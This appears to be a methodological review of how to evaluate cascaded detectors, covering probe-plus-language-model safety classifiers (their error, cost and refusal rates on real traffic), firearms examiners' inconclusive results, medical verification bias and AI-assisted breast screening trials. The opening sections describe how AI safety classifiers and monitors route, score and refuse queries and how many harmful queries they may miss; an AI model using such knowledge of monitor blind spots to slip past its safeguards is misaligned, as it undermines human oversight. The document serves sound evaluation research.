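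For the cascade, the researchers looked for the pair of thresholds with the lowest error for each number of calls to the language model. The search starts with every prompt going to the language model, then lets the probe take over the lowest-scoring prompts as "no" and the highest-scoring ones as "yes". Each takeover saves one call and changes the weighted error by a known amount. Because the two ends of the ranking don't affect each other, the search can always choose the end where the next takeover gives the lower weighted error. If the allowed number of calls falls between two pairs of thresholds, the operator can pick one of the pairs at random for each prompt.

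The best cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about 2% of the cost. Deferring more prompts than this cascade did increased the error. The paper gives the share of deferred prompts as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts cost the same, deferring either share would cost more than the reported 2%. The deferred prompts could have been shorter than average, which would explain the lower cost. This is plausible because some of the test prompts contained around 900,000 tokens.

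### How firm the Gemini result is

Kramár and colleagues warn that most points on their cost curves have overlapping confidence intervals, so the apparent order of the methods may not be real. The claim that the cascade costs far less than Flash and performs about as well is better supported than the claim that it makes fewer errors.

They also drew the curves by trying different thresholds on the test data, which they defend by saying they varied only one parameter. That does limit overfitting, and the general shape of the curves is probably right. But the lowest point on such a curve tends to be too low, for the same reason that thresholds chosen without a correction often exceed their error limit. This could matter here because the cascade's advantage over Flash is small and some of the test sets have only a few hundred prompts. Choosing the thresholds on validation data and testing that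 one cascade on new prompts would remove the problem.

The paper does not give either detector's error rate on the deferred prompts. For its error bars, it approximates the cascade's error as

(1 − f) × probe's overall error + f × language model's overall error

This would be correct for prompts deferred at random. With 8% deferred it gives 2.59%, and no value of f can bring it below Flash's 2.04%. A cascade that beats both of its detectors must therefore gain from which prompts it defers. If the 8% were measured with the same weights as the error, the probe's error on the deferred prompts would have to exceed Flash's by at least (2.64 − 2.04)/0.08 = 7.5 percentage points. The overall results are thus indirect evidence that Flash helps on the deferred prompts, but this evidence is only as strong as the cascade's lead over Flash, which is uncertain.

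### A study that measured the routed slice

In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a simple probe with a larger one on the inputs that the system passes to the larger probe. They worked with diffusion language models, which produce a whole answer at once and refine it over many steps. The simple probe scores the activations at each step, and the system counts the steps where the score is close to the decision threshold. If there are too many, the larger probe decides whether the user's prompt is harmful.

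They tested this rule on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, with settings that flagged half of the prompts as uncertain. On those prompts, two designs of larger probe were 13.5 and 12.4 percentage points more accurate than the simple probe. When the language model's own uncertainty about its words determined the routing instead, the gaps were 7.1 to 7.4 points.

The simple probe was bound to perform poorly on prompts near its own threshold, so these gaps don't show that the larger probes are better in general. The gaps are still the right figures for judging the cascade, because these are the prompts the second stage receives. Liu and colleagues also retrained the larger probes for each routing rule, so some of the difference between the rules may come from training.

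On one of the models tested, the full system scored 2.2 to 2.5 F1 points higher, averaged over two datasets, than the larger probes did when run on every prompt. Routing alone added about 1 point. Most of the remaining gain depended on training the larger probe on uncertain examples.

### Refusal rates on real traffic

Tests on labelled examples can't show how often a system will interrupt ordinary users. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this for the later Anthropic cascade from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system normally scores traffic without acting on it. A probe monitored every conversation and passed on about 5.5% of the traffic. For those conversations, the system combined the probe's score with that of a fine-tuned language model:

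final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × language model's score

Both scores are taken before conversion to probabilities. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. If every refusal came from the second stage, that stage cleared more than 99% of the queries it received. The mix of cases it received was therefore very different from that of McKenzie and colleagues, in which about half of the conversations would have been positive.

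A refusal rate is good evidence about false alarms, because false alarms can't outnumber refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused. The difference hardly matters if nearly all queries are harmless, so the FPR on that month's traffic was at most about 0.05%.

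The refusal rate gives almost no information about missed cases. Suppose 100 of a million queries are harmful and the system refuses 500. It might have refused all 100 harmful queries and 400 harmless ones, or 500 harmless queries and no harmful ones. Refusing one query in 2,000 at random would produce the same rate.

An operator can lower the refusal rate by raising the threshold, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a better detector either. The earlier cascade without a probe refused 0.036% of production traffic, less than the 0.050% refused by the later one. Without labels, nobody can tell whether the additional refusals were mistakes. The size of the reported improvement also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.050% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for its original system. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% refused by the researchers'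 own version of the previous generation in the new paper.

Labelling a sample of refused queries would show what share of refusals were correct. Finding the harmful queries that the system failed to refuse is much harder. If reviewers checked 3,000 random unrefused queries and found nothing harmful, the rule of 3 means the true rate of harmful queries among them could still be as high as 0.1%, and the system could be missing twice as many queries as it refuses.

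### Measurements that would settle the question

An evaluator can find out whether a second stage helps by running both detectors on labelled samples of routed and unrouted inputs. Suppose the first detector passes on 5% of inputs and the error rates are as follows:

| System | Error on routed 5% | Error on other 95% | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 40% | 1% | 2.95% |
| Second detector alone | 25% | 2% | 3.15% |
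| Cascade | 25% | 1% | 2.20% |
| Random 5% sent to second detector | – | – | 2.96% |

The second detector is worse overall, and sending it a random 5% of inputs does not reduce errors. The cascade still removes a quarter of the first detector's errors because it sends the second detector inputs on which that detector does better than the first. If random routing had worked as well as the cascade, the operator could have concluded that the second detector was useful but the routing rule was not.

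Both detectors should be tested on the same labelled examples, drawn from the routed inputs. The gain is the share of examples that only the second detector gets right minus the share that only the first gets right. If these shares are 27% and 12%, the gain is 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 23 points for 200 examples. With 50 examples, the interval includes zero.

Both shares can be large even when no practical routing rule can exploit them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from people and language models on 3,957 safety-related questions. On 12.7% of all the questions, a majority vote of three people was right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. The reverse was true for 15.5%. Always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence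 measure and pairing, even the routing rules that did best on the test data averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

The study is also relevant to cascades in which a person is the second stage. Without help, the groups of three were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When they chose from three candidate answers written by Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%. This suggests testing reviewers both with and without the first detector's output, although the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

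Errors on unrouted inputs need a separate check. In the table, they account for 0.95 of the cascade's 2.20 points of error, and no improvement to the second detector can remove them. One check is to send a random 1% of unrouted inputs to the second detector as well, which would increase its workload by only about a fifth. Labellers could then start with the inputs on which the detectors disagree. But this would miss inputs that both detectors get wrong, so some of the inputs on which they agree need labels too.

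## Field studies in medicine and forensic science

A cascade passes its uncertain inputs to a second detector, but a forensic laboratory or a clinic may report an uncertain case as inconclusive and stop there. The same data can give an error rate of 1% or of more than 50%, depending on how a study counts these cases.

### Three error rates from the same results

Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks on fired bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. They report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. Suppose examiners make 1,000 comparisons between bullets from different guns and report 10 identifications, all of them false matches, along with 490 eliminations and 500 inconclusives. The error rate is:

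- 10 out of 1,000, or 1%, if inconclusives count as correct
- 10 out of 500, or 2%, if the calculation leaves them out
- 510 out of 1,000, or 51%, if they count as errors

When bullets came from different guns, examiners wrongly declared a match in 1% of comparisons. Their selective risk on these comparisons, the error rate when they committed to an answer, was 2%. In 51% of these comparisons, the examination failed to establish that the guns were different.

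*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports a test in which 173 American examiners made 8,640 comparisons, each between one item of unknown origin and two from a known gun. The researchers chose guns and steel ammunition that tend to leave ambiguous marks, so the comparisons are a fixed set that experts expected to be hard. *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) recalculates the error rates under each way of counting inconclusive results.

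| Comparisons | Identified | Inconclusive | Eliminated | Error rate: inconclusives correct | Error rate: left out | Error rate: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 0.70% | 2.04% | 66.2% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 | 0.92% | 1.86% | 51.5% |
| Bullets, same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 2.92% | 3.67% | 23.4% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 1,056 | 339 | 25 | 1.76% | 2.31% | 25.6% |

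Monson and colleagues count inconclusives in the total but not as errors. According to *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025), the first reports of forensic black box studies, which also cover fingerprints and handwriting, often do the same.

The value of an identification as evidence depends on how often examiners make one among all same-gun pairs and all different-gun pairs. Examiners identified 76.6% of the bullet pairs from the same gun and 0.70% of those from different guns, so an identification was about 109 times as likely when the gun was the same. If half of the guns that police submit fired the bullet in question, about 0.9% of identifications will be false. If only one in ten did, 7.6% will be false.

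### Is an inconclusive result a mistake?

Marks on a bullet can be faint, damaged or corroded. Monson and colleagues argue that an examiner who reports an inconclusive result in such cases instead of guessing has made no error, because the examiner has made no claim about which gun fired the bullet. They also think that counting inconclusive results together with false matches would combine a harmful mistake with a safeguard against it.

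But this way of counting rewards caution, and an examiner who called every comparison inconclusive would never make an error. *A call for open science in forensics* objects that each examiner's personal standard for an inconclusive result directly affects the measured accuracy.

Dorfman and Valliant review a compromise by Dror and Scurich, who count an inconclusive result as an error only when the marks were clear enough to decide. If a study hasn't established which marks were clear, its results only give a range for the error rate. For bullets from different guns, that range is 0.70% to 66.2%.

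Some inconclusive results probably reflect the limits of examiners rather than of the marks. In one experiment that Dorfman and Valliant describe, an algorithm that compared a single kind of mark from one model of pistol made errors in 1.25% of comparisons and left none undecided. Examiners who saw some of the same comparisons called 28.2% of them inconclusive. The result may not extend to other guns or marks.

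*Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2020) re-analysed earlier firearms studies and found that in some regions examiners reached inconclusive results notably more often when the guns were different. If inconclusive results depended only on the quality of the marks, they should be about equally common for same-gun and different-gun comparisons. In the test by Monson and colleagues, examiners called 20% of same-gun bullet comparisons inconclusive and 65% of different-gun ones. Some laboratories forbid eliminations based on fine marks alone, but only 7% of the examiners worked under such a policy, far too few to explain the gap.

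An inconclusive result is evidence that, on average, favours the suspect. For bullets, it was about three times as likely when they came from different guns as when they came from the same gun. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* also found that inconclusive decisions predicted that the guns were different.

The examiners also graded their inconclusive results: A leaned towards a match, B was neutral and C leaned towards an elimination. Grade C was ten times as common for bullets from different guns as for bullets from the same gun (26.2% against 2.6%), and 14 times as common for cartridge cases. Grade A was about equally common for both kinds of bullet pair (9.4% and 9.0%), so for bullets it did not favour a match. A court told only that a result was "inconclusive" can't tell which grade the examiner gave.

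### Examiners who know it is a test

Dorfman and Valliant accept that most inconclusives in real casework are not errors. They are more worried that examiners who answered "inconclusive" in a study might have declared a false match in casework. The volunteers knew they were being tested and that their profession's reputation was at stake, which may have made them cautious. In a real case, information about the suspect may make an examiner more likely to declare a match.

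If examiners had instead reported identifications in 1% of the 1,861 inconclusive comparisons of bullets from different guns, the false-match rate would have been 1.4%, double the published rate. With 5%, it would have been 4.0%. When examiners re-examined bullets from different guns, they chose the same category as before only 64.7% of the time.

Blind tests can directly check the suspicion that volunteers call comparisons inconclusive to avoid visible errors. *Blind testing in firearms* describes a programme in Houston that has slipped mock cases into ordinary casework for over five years, without telling examiners which cases are tests. The examiners called 74% of different-gun comparisons and 31% of same-gun comparisons inconclusive. Overall, about 60% of their answers were correct and 40% were inconclusive, so few could have been false matches. Although they didn't know they were being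 tested, they called results inconclusive at least as often as the volunteers did. This weakens the suspicion, but the results are preliminary and come from one laboratory, which used different guns from the volunteer studies.

Self-selection among volunteers is a separate problem. Of the 256 examiners who received the first package in the study by Monson and colleagues, about a third returned no results and another third dropped out before the end. Ten examiners made all 20 false matches on bullets. To allow for this concentration of errors, Monson and colleagues gave each examiner a separate error probability, which produced a 95% interval of 0.31% to 1.42% for the false-match rate. An exact interval that treated all comparisons as independent would be narrower, at about 0.4% to 1.1%. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that weaker examiners were less likely to take part.

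### How medicine reports inconclusive tests

Medical researchers face the same choice when a scan or blood test gives no clear answer. In *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013) looked at reviews covering 1,156 studies of medical tests and found that only 35% adequately reported whether any results were inconclusive.

Invalid results, such as those from a contaminated sample, differ from valid results that fall between positive and negative. Repeating the test may resolve an invalid result, but a valid inconclusive result will probably come back the same. Researchers should list invalid results separately, with their causes, and report valid results in a table with three rows (positive, inconclusive and negative) and two columns (disease present and absent), so that readers can recalculate the error rates under their own assumptions.

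For a summary figure, Shinkins and colleagues recommend counting inconclusive results according to what happens to the patient next. Their example is a scan for bladder cancer that was inconclusive in 15% of patients. Doctors would have to examine these patients with a camera, as they would after a positive scan, so their results count as positive. When these patients are left out, 99% of positive results are correct, and specificity, the share of healthy patients with a negative result, is 100%. Counting them as positive lowers these figures to 58% and 83%.

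In a firearms case, an inconclusive result doesn't link the suspect's gun to the crime, so it should count as an elimination when measuring how often innocent people face a false match and how often examiners fail to link the right gun. For bullets, this gives rates of 0.70% and 23.4%, respectively. Counting inconclusive results as eliminations is one of the four options that Hofmann and colleagues compare. It leaves out one harm, because a suspect whose gun was not involved loses evidence that might have cleared them when the result is inconclusive. A full table of counts shows how often this happens.

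*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends counting every inconclusive result as wrong, whether or not the patient has the disease. This gives a useful worst-case estimate of accuracy, but it treats a request for another test as a wrong diagnosis.

### When nobody checks the negatives

If researchers never learn the truth about some inputs, no way of counting the results can help. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are positive, and a detector flags 500 inputs, including 80 of the positives. If reviewers check only the flagged inputs, the only positives they know of are the 80 the detector caught, so its TPR (which doctors call sensitivity) appears to be 100%. The true figure is 80%, because the other 20 positives are among the 9,500 inputs that nobody checked. This error is called verification bias.

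Doctors often have good reasons not to check a test's result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a scan for tumours that have spread. A surgeon can sample a spot that the scan shows, but wouldn't know where to sample if the scan shows nothing. The best test for blood clots in the lungs carries a risk of serious complications, so giving it to patients who probably have no clot would be unethical.

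If reviewers have checked at least some of the unflagged inputs, a correction by Begg and Greenes can estimate how many positives the detector missed:

corrected TPR = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged inputs, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of positives among the checked inputs of each kind. The correction weights each checked input, as in the earlier example of oversampling uncertain inputs.

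In the example, n₁p₁ is 80. If reviewers also check a random 190 of the 9,500 unflagged inputs, each checked input represents 50. Their chance of finding at least one of the 20 missed positives is only 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.

| Missed positives found | Probability | Corrected TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 62% |
| 2 | 5% | 44% |

None of these estimates is close to the true 80%. If the reviewers find nothing, the 95% upper limit on the number of missed positives is about 148, so the TPR could still be as low as 35%. They would have to check about 1,320 unflagged inputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed positive.

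### How unstable the correction can be

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. The test had a true AUROC of 0.75. When everyone's disease status was known, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.73 and 0.77. When only 10% of people were checked for the disease, mostly those with high test results, the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. The corrected estimates were right on average, but no more precise than estimates from a study of 100 people who were all checked. Nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true AUROC only 77% of the time.

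Published results can be just as fragile. Cronin and Vickers re-examined a study of self-collected swabs for detecting cervical disease, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The researchers had checked 122 of 435 women and found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the corrected sensitivity to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans had checked 1,853 of 14,273 patients and found 32 missed cases. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and eight more missed cases would have lowered it only to 62%. The stability of the corrected sensitivity therefore depends more on the number of missed cases found than on the size of the study.

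With enough of them, the correction can be informative. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applied it to a needle test for breast cancer, and the estimated sensitivity fell from 97% to 86%.

The correction also assumes that, among inputs with the same test result, the decision to check is unrelated to whether the input is positive. Random sampling guarantees this, but doctors' ordinary decisions may not. Suppose the 190 unflagged people in the example are those with worrying symptoms, and five of them are positive. The correction would then estimate 250 missed positives instead of 20, and a TPR of 24% instead of 80%. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers can't test the assumption with the study's own data, because the results they would need are missing. If researchers have recorded symptoms and other reasons for checking, they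 can use them to improve the estimate.

Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, recommend checking a random share of people with negative results. In their data from a study of three screening tests for prostate cancer, 221 men had negative results on all three, and the only one who had a biopsy was chosen because software had spotted a lesion on his scan. The correction uses his result to represent the other 220, even though he was not chosen at random.

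Some studies check negative results with a different and usually weaker method than they use for positive ones. de Groot and colleagues discuss a test for elbow fractures in which patients with a positive result had an X-ray and those with a negative result got a follow-up phone call. An X-ray would show a small fracture that heals without treatment, but the phone call might miss it. However, 181 patients with negative results did have X-rays. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the results, the share of negative results that were right fell below the 97% needed to rule out fractures safely. They advise reporting accuracy separately for each method of checking.

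### Simulating AI referral in breast screening

Breast screening has the same difficulty, because doctors can't take tissue samples from every woman whose scan looks normal. They learn of many missed cancers only when these appear between screening rounds (called interval cancers).

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used past scans from the German screening programme to simulate a system that refers uncertain cases to a radiologist. An AI model, like the first detector in a cascade, classified scans scoring below one threshold as normal and those scoring above a second, higher threshold as suspicious. For scans in between, the simulation used the original radiologist's decision.

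The researchers chose the thresholds on one set of scans and tested them on others, including 82,851 from two clinics that had supplied no training data. They had collected extra cancer cases, so they weighted the results to match the screening population.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI, with uncertain scans referred | 89.8% | 94.3% |

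The AI did worse than a radiologist overall, but the two combined did better than either alone. The AI classified 63% of scans as normal without referring them to the radiologist. The radiologist's decisions on the referred scans are the same in the first and last rows, so the whole gain comes from scans that the AI decided.

Leibig and colleagues also report that the AI's AUROC was 0.951 on all scans and 0.982 on the scans where it was confident. Removing the middling scores raises the AUROC of almost any useful detector, so some increase was to be expected. For the flawless detector with evenly spread scores, keeping only scores below 0.25 or above 0.75 raises the AUROC from 0.833 to 0.917. The results in the table are better evidence for the system because they cover every scan.

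The simulation still leaves out two important things. The first is the cancers that both original radiologists missed. All the cancers in the data were found at screening, where two radiologists read each scan, so the pair has a sensitivity of 100% by definition. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study of 249,402 screenings, shows how much this can affect a comparison. At a threshold matching the first radiologist's specificity, a different AI system found 78% of the cancers detected at screening, while the radiologist found 85%. But the AI flagged 117 of the interval cancers, and the radiologist flagged only 39. The AI found 62.6% of both kinds combined and the radiologist found 63.5%, so most of the gap disappears. The German simulation may therefore underestimate what its AI could add.

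The study also did not measure how radiologists would respond to the AI. Leibig and colleagues assumed in their simulation that radiologists would accept all the AI's confident answers, including the wrong ones, and would read the referred scans just as they had read them in the ordinary stream of cases. They acknowledge that only a study with radiologists using the system could test these assumptions. Vara, a company that develops such software, funded the research and employed several of the researchers.

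### The Swedish randomised trial

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a trial of an AI system in actual breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan.

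*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that, in the AI group, scans with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and scans with a high score went to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. Unlike the German simulation, the trial had a person read every scan, and it gave the extra reading to scans with the highest scores instead of those with middling ones.

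| Result (95% interval) | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but not significantly so, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had planned to test whether AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and the upper limit of 18% just meets that standard. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-supported screening doesn't cause many more interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that the screening prevents any.

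Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from extra cancers found at screening. The published rates, combined with the group sizes given in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, followed by 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*, had already reported 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without.

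These counts suggest that some verification bias remains. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet about 420 were found in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Chance may explain part of the difference. The rest are probably cancers in the standard group that were still undetected at the end of follow-up, which would mean that the group's sensitivity of 73.8% is too high. Some of these cancers might have appeared later, and others might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better main outcome because finding more cancers at screening helps women only if it prevents later illness.

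### What randomising the whole pathway achieves

The trial avoids the problems of score-selected slices because it assigned women to groups at random. The comparison includes every woman in both groups, whatever her score, so it can't favour the AI by leaving out scans on which the AI was uncertain. The results also reflect any effects of the score, such as radiologists trusting the software too much or reading flagged scans more carefully. Follow-up revealed interval cancers in both groups, including among women whose scans had looked normal.

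The overall result doesn't show whether the system was safe in each score band. Suppose that, with standard reading, 60 of the 93 interval cancers would have been in women with low or intermediate scores and 33 in women with high scores. The 82 in the AI group could then be split 53 and 29, an improvement in both bands. They could also be split 70 and 12, which would mean that having only one reader caused ten more missed cancers in the lower band while the software prevented 21 in the upper one. A hospital would want to keep the second reader for lower scores only if the split were 70 and 12.

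The lower bands can contain many of the interval cancers. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked back at 1,254 cancers that an AI system had scored from 1 to 10. The system gave the top score to 93% of the cancers found at screening but only 40% of the interval cancers. The results show how the system scored the interval cancers, but not whether a second radiologist would have found them.

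Researchers could get closer to an answer by running the software on the standard group's scans and comparing women with similar scores across the two groups. This would be a fair comparison of the two ways of reading, because a score computed from the scan alone doesn't depend on which group the woman was in. But it would be imprecise: a score band with half of the interval cancers and the same 12% reduction would have a 95% interval from about 42% lower to 34% higher. The comparison also couldn't separate the effect of the number of readers from the effect of the software's help in detecting cancers, because the trial changed both at once.

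A new trial could separate these effects by giving all radiologists the software's help and randomly assigning a second reader to some of the low-scoring scans. But interval cancers are rare, so the trial would have to be very large. If a second reader makes no difference, it would need about 470 interval cancers in each group for an 80% chance of showing that single reading raises the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. At one interval cancer per 1,000 women, that is about 470,000 women in each group.
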